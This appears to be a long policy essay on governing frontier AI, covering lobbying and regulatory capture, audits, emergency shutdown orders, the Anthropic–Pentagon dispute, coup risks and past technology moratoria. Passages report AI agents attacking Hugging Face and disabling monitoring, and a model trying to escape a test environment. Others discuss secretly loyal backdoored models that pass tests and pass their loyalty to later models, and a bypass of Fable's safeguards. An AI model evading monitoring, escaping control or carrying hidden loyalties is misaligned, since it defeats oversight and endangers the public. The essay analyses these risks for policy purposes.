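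Companies rarely need to bribe officials to influence them. Officials who depend on a company for information see the problem as the company describes it. Those who hope to work in the industry may avoid offending it, and those who admire a company's engineers may stop questioning them. Companies also fund researchers and think tanks that advise governments.

Kevin Wei and colleagues studied these channels in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) by interviewing 17 experts on American AI policy. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems politicians discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information in 9. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. A study of 17 people can show what informed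 observers worry about, but it cannot measure how much influence the companies have.

The AI industry's political spending has grown quickly. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic spent about the same in 2025, while Meta spent about $26 million lobbying on all its interests, including AI. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. It opposes most state regulation of AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

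The people who write AI rules, those who enforce them and those who must obey them also come from the same small field, and they move between jobs within it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53, lists 18 writers and advisers. One now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at the state office that receives incident reports. This is not evidence of wrongdoing, and a government that refused to hire from this field would have few experts to choose from.

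The Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI and would issue emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, has already faced questions about its independence. Its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer they suspected of smuggling chips. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case passed to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and it placed Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November.

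Politicians can also weaken a regulator's independence. CAISSI's officials now have instructions to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News, and critics fear that the administration will soften findings that embarrass the industry. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The change would put the testers closer to a president who has promised not to "stifle" the companies they test, though supporters say it could also bring the centre more money and attention.

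### Whether warnings of extinction serve the leading companies

Some critics think AI companies want regulation and talk about catastrophe to get it. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a commentary from September 2026, argues that audits and legal duties of care require lawyers and compliance staff whom open-weight developers, unlike the largest laboratories, cannot afford. The companies' positions on actual proposals are a way to test the critics' claim.

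| Proposal | What companies did |
|---|---|
| A federal licensing agency, 2023 | OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress to create one |
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | OpenAI lobbied against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic cautiously favoured an amended version; Elon Musk supported it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted the state to accept federal or European arrangements instead |
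| State laws on training data and high-risk AI, 2025–26 | xAI sued California and Colorado to block them |
| A stronger SB 53, August 2026 | OpenAI asked for it |

If the warnings were mainly a way to keep out competitors, the leading companies should have supported strict and expensive rules. Altman proposed such rules early on, but most of the companies opposed them when they had a chance of passing. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against stronger provisions. *xAI v. Bonta* (Simpson) describes xAI's constitutional challenge to California's law on training data.

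OpenAI's change of position fits the critics' theory better. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company asked for a stronger SB 53 a month after its models attacked Hugging Face. In September it dropped its opposition to four California bills. The company, which is under investigation, may sincerely have changed its mind, or it may prefer rules it can help write. Either way, SB 53 exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, which gives start-ups an advantage.

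The critics' theory also fails to explain why the same warnings come from people who would gain nothing from protecting the leading companies, such as campaigners who want those companies to stop their main work. The theory is more convincing about the form that rules take. A large company will usually prefer paperwork to a limit on what it may build, and would rather choose its own auditor than answer to an inspector it cannot dismiss.

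### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation shows the risk of a regulator letting a company check its own work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot examine every part of every aircraft, so it authorised about 1,500 Boeing employees to do much of the certification. Roughly 45 FAA officials oversaw them.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the nose was too high. At first MCAS could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the program act at low speeds, where it relied on a single sensor. Key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. The agency also accepted Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

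In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the program on a Lion Air flight, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

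A 2020 report by the House transportation committee described a conflict of interest among Boeing employees who did work for the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported perceiving potential undue pressure. Boeing wanted to avoid costly simulator training for pilots, which gave it a reason to present MCAS as a minor feature.

The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became very safe, so delegation alone does not explain the crashes. Delegation failed here because Boeing made a critical change late and the FAA had too few people to notice. An AI developer can change a model far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft, and AI regulators lack the FAA's decades of accident data and its tested standards. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the employees who act for it and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. A law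 on AI could include both measures from the start.

### Paying for honest auditors

Independent verifiers could supply expertise that governments lack. Illinois already requires outside safety audits, according to KTVU, and a Democratic congressman told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both support third-party auditing. But when developers choose their own verifiers, as under the FRONTIER Act, the verifiers have a reason to be lenient.

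An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for a random half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

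A government could likewise assign AI verifiers at random and pay them from a levy on developers. Random assignment would help less if there were only two or three qualified verifiers and their staff all hoped for jobs at the developers. Rechecking their work would also be harder, because there is no standard instrument for measuring deception by an AI model, as there is for smoke.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments require AI companies to buy supervision from licensed private regulators. The state would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate. Private regulators would compete to find the cheapest way of achieving them, and would lose their licences if they failed. They could pay higher salaries than a government and replace outdated methods without waiting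 for a legislature.

Private regulation could work well where accidents are frequent, because the state can see which regulators are failing. It cannot work in the same way for catastrophes, because a record without any is weak evidence that the risk is low. If ten developers each ran an independent 5.8% risk of catastrophe every year, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them had one in five years. The state would have to judge private regulators by test results and near misses instead, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped they would supply.

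### Emergency orders and incident reports

Emergency powers are useful only if officials discover the danger in time. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that defied a shutdown order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, as HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* explains. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended, so a shutdown order at that point could only have prevented another attack.

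The bill covers companies that offer an expensive AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Read literally, it might not cover a prototype that only a company's staff use. Pre-release tests also miss such systems.

Incident reports could give officials earlier warning. GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones, and developers would have to preserve the relevant data, fix the problems and share what they learned. A regulator would then learn of a model's failed attempt to escape a test environment before one succeeded.

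Companies may hide problems if every report brings a punishment. Timothy Laseter, a business professor quoted in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), calls this the worst outcome. In the California lawsuit, Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports about agents that disabled monitoring, which gives companies a reason to worry about reporting. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements that would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

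Aviation has long used this compromise. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. A separate board investigates crashes, and people suing for damages cannot by law use its reports as evidence, though they can use the underlying facts. Similar rules for AI would let investigators publish what went wrong without protecting reckless companies.

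## Whether state control would concentrate too much power

A government strong enough to stop every company from building superintelligence might also be strong enough to take the technology for itself. People who fear this often accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that it would be safer under a president's control than a chief executive's.

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Legislators got past them and voted within three hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office, it credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Drones and AI systems that obeyed only the president would have carried out those orders fully.

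### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI systems could help a few people take over a country. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

One risk is that AI systems will be loyal to whoever is in charge. A government might replace officials, analysts and eventually soldiers with AI, each time for an ordinary reason such as cost. If the systems follow the head of government even when an order is illegal, the people who might have refused it will no longer be in those jobs.

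Another risk is secret loyalty. A chief executive, or an engineer with enough access, could train a model to behave normally while secretly serving him. Ministries and armies might then buy the model after it passes its tests. If it also helps to train later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them, so one act of tampering could affect systems he never touched.

The remaining mechanism is exclusive access. If a company automates its own research and pulls far ahead of its rivals, a few insiders could set a million copies of its best model to work on hacking and political strategy before anyone outside the company knew the model existed.

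According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the people most likely to attempt a coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, also discusses alternatives to a conventional military coup, including private groups that build their own AI-controlled forces and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks on their power. Since some of the likely plotters run companies, leaving companies free of state control would not remove the danger.

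Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards against each mechanism. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, and outside auditors would search them for hidden loyalties. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing too many systems. Companies would disclose what their models can do and share access with independent bodies so that, for example, a legislature would have AI as capable as the president's.

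This argument concerns future systems and assumes that AI will reliably obey whoever commands it. If engineers cannot make AI reliably obedient, a plotter cannot depend on it, and loss of control is the greater danger. The risk of a coup therefore grows as researchers learn to make AI obey.

### Regulating companies and owning the technology

A government that owned an AI developer could order it to use the AI for the government's own ends, whereas a regulator could only refuse permission. Even a corrupt licensing official could not put the AI to work for himself, because he would not have the models' weights, the data centres or the engineers.

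Some state powers fall between regulation and ownership. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the American president direct private companies to supply what national defence requires. A company under such an order remains privately owned but loses much of its say over who uses its product.

The case for outright state control rests mainly on security. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *Situational Awareness* that the American government would have its own superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that start-ups could not keep their model weights from Chinese spies, and that a technology that could decide wars belonged under a military chain of command. A project with a secure lead could also slow down for safety without being overtaken. At the end of 2026 the leading American developers are still in private hands.

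Others want a single laboratory owned by many countries, like the consortium that Miotti and Wasil proposed. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis set out a similar plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Such a laboratory would end the race between companies and give smaller countries a share of the benefits, but the biggest contributor might still dominate. Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964, allotted votes by investment, and the United States started with about 61%.

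In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a rival model in which private companies develop AI under government regulation and sell shares to investors worldwide. Foreigners who own part of the leading company have less reason to fear its success, and investors already understand company law, but not the rules for a multinational laboratory. The obvious drawback is that people without savings would own no shares. Selling shares widely also need not spread control, since Anthropic's founders kept a majority of the votes when the company floated.

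| Arrangement | Who can stop the work | Who can put the AI to use | Likely route to seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies under a regulator | The company, the regulator and the courts | Each company and its customers | Insiders at the leading company, or a government that commandeers it |
| National project | The government | The government | An order from the head of government |
| Multinational laboratory | The member states | The member states jointly | The host country takes over the site |
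| Open Global Investment | The company and its host government | The company and its customers | The host government or the controlling shareholders |

Critics of a single project reply that it would be easier to seize than several. Hadshar and Davidson leaned against a single project for this reason in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A simple calculation partly supports them. Suppose each AI project independently has a 10% chance of coming under a faction's secret control. With a single project, the chance of a takeover is 10%. With five equally strong projects, a faction might need three to overcome the others, and the chance of at least three coming under secret control is about 0.9%.

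However, the chance that a faction takes control of at least one of the five projects is 41%. Having several projects is safer if the others can resist the captured one, and more dangerous if one is enough to cause a catastrophe, for instance by releasing a pathogen. The calculation also assumes that the risk to each project is independent. If a president can give orders to all five, they offer little more protection than one.

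### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the American government twice clashed with Anthropic over who decides what happens to its models. The first dispute was over military use. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the models.

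In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to sabotage or spying. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential, rather than as a danger to national security, and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

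Anthropic did not give in. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

The California court ruled for the company on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a proper hearing beforehand. The government justified its three actions only with a four-page memorandum, written after it had taken two of them. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. MeriTalk reported that Lin permanently blocked the designation before her but left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

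The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the other law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest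 and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The department may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not shut Anthropic out of the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s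 Case Next?*).

The department has a reasonable argument about military authority. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, complains that an important supplier created uncertainty by reserving control over lawful military uses of its technology. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the department can respect that principle by buying from another supplier, whereas Hegseth's original order would also have punished Anthropic in its dealings with other customers.

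Anthropic kept its limits and lost the department's business. Its refusal did not prevent the uses it objected to, because Hegseth had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. A company that declines to take part cannot decide what the state does with a technology its rivals also sell.

### The June order against Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order under export-control law to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

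Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model. No American law gave officials a general power to recall dangerous models, but an export law had almost the same effect.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It claimed that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and outsiders could not tell who was right without the government's evidence.

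About two weeks later, the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Earlier reports said Amazon and other companies had warned the department about the models.

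In this case the state prevailed within hours. The company complied before contesting the decision, and it got its products reinstated by negotiating with the department that had suspended them. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Officials can act quickly against a dangerous model, which weakens the claim that government is always too slow. An administration that wanted to punish a critic could act just as quickly. Nobody has shown that the June order was retaliation, but it came less than four months after the president publicly attacked the company, and the lack of published reasons made retaliation hard to rule out.

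### Whether a halt needs mass surveillance

Opponents of a moratorium often say that a government could enforce one only by watching everyone. The best-known version of this fear is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most are useful or mixed, but a "black ball" would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. In one example, anyone can make a nuclear weapon by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass, and with billions of people alive, someone would do it.

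Bostrom argued that such a world might survive only with extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagined a "freedom tag" that everyone would have to wear, with cameras and microphones that send data to computers and, if something looks suspicious, to human officers. He did not recommend introducing it now. He warned that even a well-meant system would risk tyranny, because later rulers could use it for repression.

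The comparison with AI depends on how easily developers can get what they need. Glass and metal are in every home, but frontier training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, uses this difference to defend Plan A, which would require chip factories, large buyers and data centres to register and admit inspectors. Alexander compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies without turning the country into a police state.

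A leading AI chip costs about $40,000, so few people own one for everyday use. Ordinary devices are a poor substitute because linking them wastes much of their computing power. The largest successful training run spread across many sites reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Alexander thinks not even the Chinese government could assemble that many devices in secret.

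His argument is persuasive for the next few years, but it would weaken as algorithms improve. At the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, a model as good as today's best would need 243 times less computation after five years. A secret developer could then train it on roughly one in every 2,400 to 4,900 of today's devices. Governments would have to monitor more hardware, restrict research or accept that the halt was failing. Restrictions on research like those in the MIRI draft are hard to enforce without watching what researchers write and discuss. A halt that lasts for decades could therefore come closer to what Bostrom described than a short one, which requires governments to supervise an industry.

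Preventing misuse of available models raises a separate privacy problem. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks on its safeguards. Alexander points out that OpenAI employees debated whether to report a user to the police months before that person killed eight people in Canada. Companies do this monitoring even without a halt, and Plan A would end much of it by requiring consumer AI services to keep no data.

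Alexander concedes that Plan A would cause one real loss of freedom by banning the training of new open-weight models after 2030. To compensate, the plan would require companies to publish their research and would give other countries a share of computing power. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban and leave out the measures that spread power.

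### Checks that separate oversight from seizure

Published rules make abuse easier to recognise. If a law defines which dangers justify an order, requires officials to state their reasons and ends the order after a fixed time, a court or a journalist can compare the order with the law. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would meet most of these conditions. The June letter met few of them. The government could have published the legal grounds and the general nature of the danger while keeping technical details secret.

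Courts can correct officials who break the rules, but slowly. Judge Lin's final ruling came six months after Hegseth's order, about as long as one American developer usually stays ahead of another. Judges also tend to defer to the government on security. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during an active conflict. A quick hearing before an independent judge would help, especially if the government had to show the judge its evidence in private.

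States should also separate the power to stop AI from the power to use it. An agency that can halt a model should not be able to demand that the developer hand it over, and the army should not license the systems it wants to buy. If Congress had to approve any public takeover of a developer, a president could not use an emergency order to take ownership of the company. Dividing authority slows decisions, so one official might still need the power to suspend a model for a few days without anyone else's approval.

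Having several developers prevents any one of them from dominating, but it did little to limit the Defense Department, because the department could look for another company if Anthropic wouldn't remove its restrictions. The Washington court's reasoning also complicates Davidson's safeguards. The majority treated built-in restrictions as evidence of risk, so a developer that trained its military models to refuse unlawful orders could look like an unreliable supplier. Legislation could solve both problems by requiring every military model to refuse to help with a coup or with mass surveillance of citizens. The department could not then avoid the limits by changing suppliers, and no company would risk its contracts by respecting them.

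## What earlier moratoria on technology achieved

A government needs less power to enforce a halt if most developers would comply anyway. Supporters of an AI moratorium point out that scientists and states have stopped dangerous work before, while opponents expect somebody to cheat. Six cases since 1958 provide evidence for both views.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some feared they would create a germ that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside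 cells.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the pause on recombinant DNA experiments. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a secret experiment could have gone unnoticed, but the field was small, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for most of the work and could withhold funding.

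The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). The NIH adopted their provisional rules the next day and did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978, after experience had suggested that the danger was small. Fredrickson notes that the pause postponed the experiments that could have revealed how dangerous the research was.

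Commercial pressure appeared almost at once. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, they kept working with the results for a time before destroying them. The new company Genentech legally avoided the rules by building an artificial gene. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes, partly because economic self-interest had grown.

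### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

In autumn 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only nuclear powers, stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. They did not sign a treaty, and France, which had not joined them, tested its first bomb in 1960.

Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground test could pass for an earthquake. The Western powers therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in principle in 1957 but would not specify how many, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Soviet leaders feared inspectors would discover they had exaggerated how many weapons they could deliver.

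Weapons establishments pressed for new nuclear tests from the beginning of the moratorium, according to Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (2011). The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, after 34 months. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, blamed Western threats of war over Germany (Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*). President Kennedy complained that the Soviets had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation" (quoted in Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*). The Soviet Union's secret preparations gave it a head start. The United States carried out a small underground test two weeks later, but took almost eight months to begin a large series in the atmosphere.

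Public anger about radioactive fallout pushed the governments to resume negotiations. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The treaty has lasted far longer than the moratorium, probably because it covered only tests that the parties could detect without inspectors and let them keep testing underground.

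### Biological weapons since 1975

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It took effect in March 1975 and has 188 parties (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, which was easier for a country with a large nuclear arsenal. The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

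The Soviet Union joined the treaty and cheated from the start. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that it had begun a weapons programme using recombinant DNA even before the Asilomar conference, whose organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. The organisation Biopreparat hid much of the Soviet work behind civilian drug and biotechnology companies. Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years, and the Soviet system as a whole could produce hundreds of tons of agent at each of at least nine sites (*Nuclear blindness*).

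In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned the scale of the biological weapons programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the breach in 1992.

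Imperiale and Casadevall credit the Biological Weapons Convention with keeping the world safe, since nobody documented a biological attack by one state on another in its first 50 years. The absence of attacks may be due as much to the weapons themselves, which are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own people. The convention did not stop a determined state from developing the weapons, and an AI moratorium would have to prevent development.

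### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

Some virologists make pathogens more contagious or deadlier to study how a pandemic might begin. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It didn't need anyone's agreement because it was withholding its own money. It could only ask privately funded scientists to pause, and the policy did not bind other governments.

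Officials checked compliance by reading grant proposals and progress reports. NIH director Francis Collins told the New York Times in December 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions. The government lifted the pause that month and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

A dispute about bat viruses exposed the weakness of relying on researchers to report their own results. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause on gain-of-function funding did not cover work on hybrid bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, which it funded through an American group, EcoHealth Alliance. It required the group to report at once if a hybrid grew much better than expected. In October 2021 the NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that one hybrid made mice sicker. President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function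 research in May 2025.

### Heritable gene editing

CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing DNA, made it feasible to alter an embryo in ways its descendants would inherit. *Trust in Science* compares the response with that of the 1970s, because in both cases informal discussions led to a published call for restraint and then to a large conference. At the CRISPR conference in Washington in December 2015, the organisers from American, British and Chinese scientific academies called it irresponsible to use the method to make babies until it was safe and had broad public support.

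The scientists' statement against implanting edited embryos was not legally binding. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He had forged an ethics approval, and several American scientists had known of his plans without alerting the authorities. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade the procedure but carried no criminal penalty, so in 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021.

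The consensus against heritable genome editing held for three years until one scientist with an ordinary laboratory ignored it, but it has not collapsed. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis and colleagues, 2020) found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice and none explicitly permitted it.

### The Montreal Protocol

Refrigerators and insulating foam once contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer that blocks harmful sunlight. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed an agreement to reduce CFCs, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. Companies such as DuPont, the largest producer, could sell substitutes. Rich countries pay poorer ones to switch, and members may not trade in the banned chemicals with outsiders. Governments report their production each year, and scientists can check the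 totals by measuring the chemicals in the air.

Atmospheric measurements exposed the most serious known breach of the Montreal Protocol. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka and colleagues, 2018) found that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had fallen only half as fast since 2012 as before. Emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher, although reported production was close to zero. Undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11 because it was cheap.

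*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby and colleagues, 2019) used data from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. China inspected factories and punished offenders. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park and colleagues, 2021) reported that emissions from the region had returned to their earlier level by 2019.

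### Whether restraint usually fails

| Case | Capable actors | Visibility | Value | Substitutes | Penalty for breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Dozens of laboratories | Low until publication | Scientific, with an industry just beginning | Other experiments | Disgrace, loss of grants | Held for 7 months |
| Nuclear tests | Three states, then four | High in the air, low underground | High, military | Few | Rivals resume testing | Held for 34 months |
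| Biological weapons | Dozens of states | Low | Moderate, military | Nuclear weapons, for a few states | A complaint that the Soviet Union could veto | Secret breach from the start |
| Gain-of-function research | Dozens of laboratories | Low outside grant reports | Mainly scientific | Safer experiments | Loss of federal funding | Held for 3 years, with exemptions |
| Heritable gene editing | Hundreds of laboratories and clinics | Low until a birth | Small so far | Embryo screening | Weak before 2018 | Breached after 3 years |
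| Montreal Protocol | A few large producers, many small factories | High, through air measurements | High, commercial | Good | Trade limits, national penalties | In force since 1989, with one large breach reversed |

Restraint has sometimes worked. The Montreal Protocol ended a profitable global business, and the two laboratory pauses did what their organisers intended.

But those pauses are weak support for the claim that restraint has often worked. They were short and covered a narrow set of experiments, and most of the scientists depended on the same funder. The Montreal Protocol is the only case in the table in which states gave up something of high value for decades, and they had good substitutes. The nuclear moratorium came closest to testing whether restraint can last when a technology is valuable and its substitutes are poor, but it had very few participants and broke down within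 three years.

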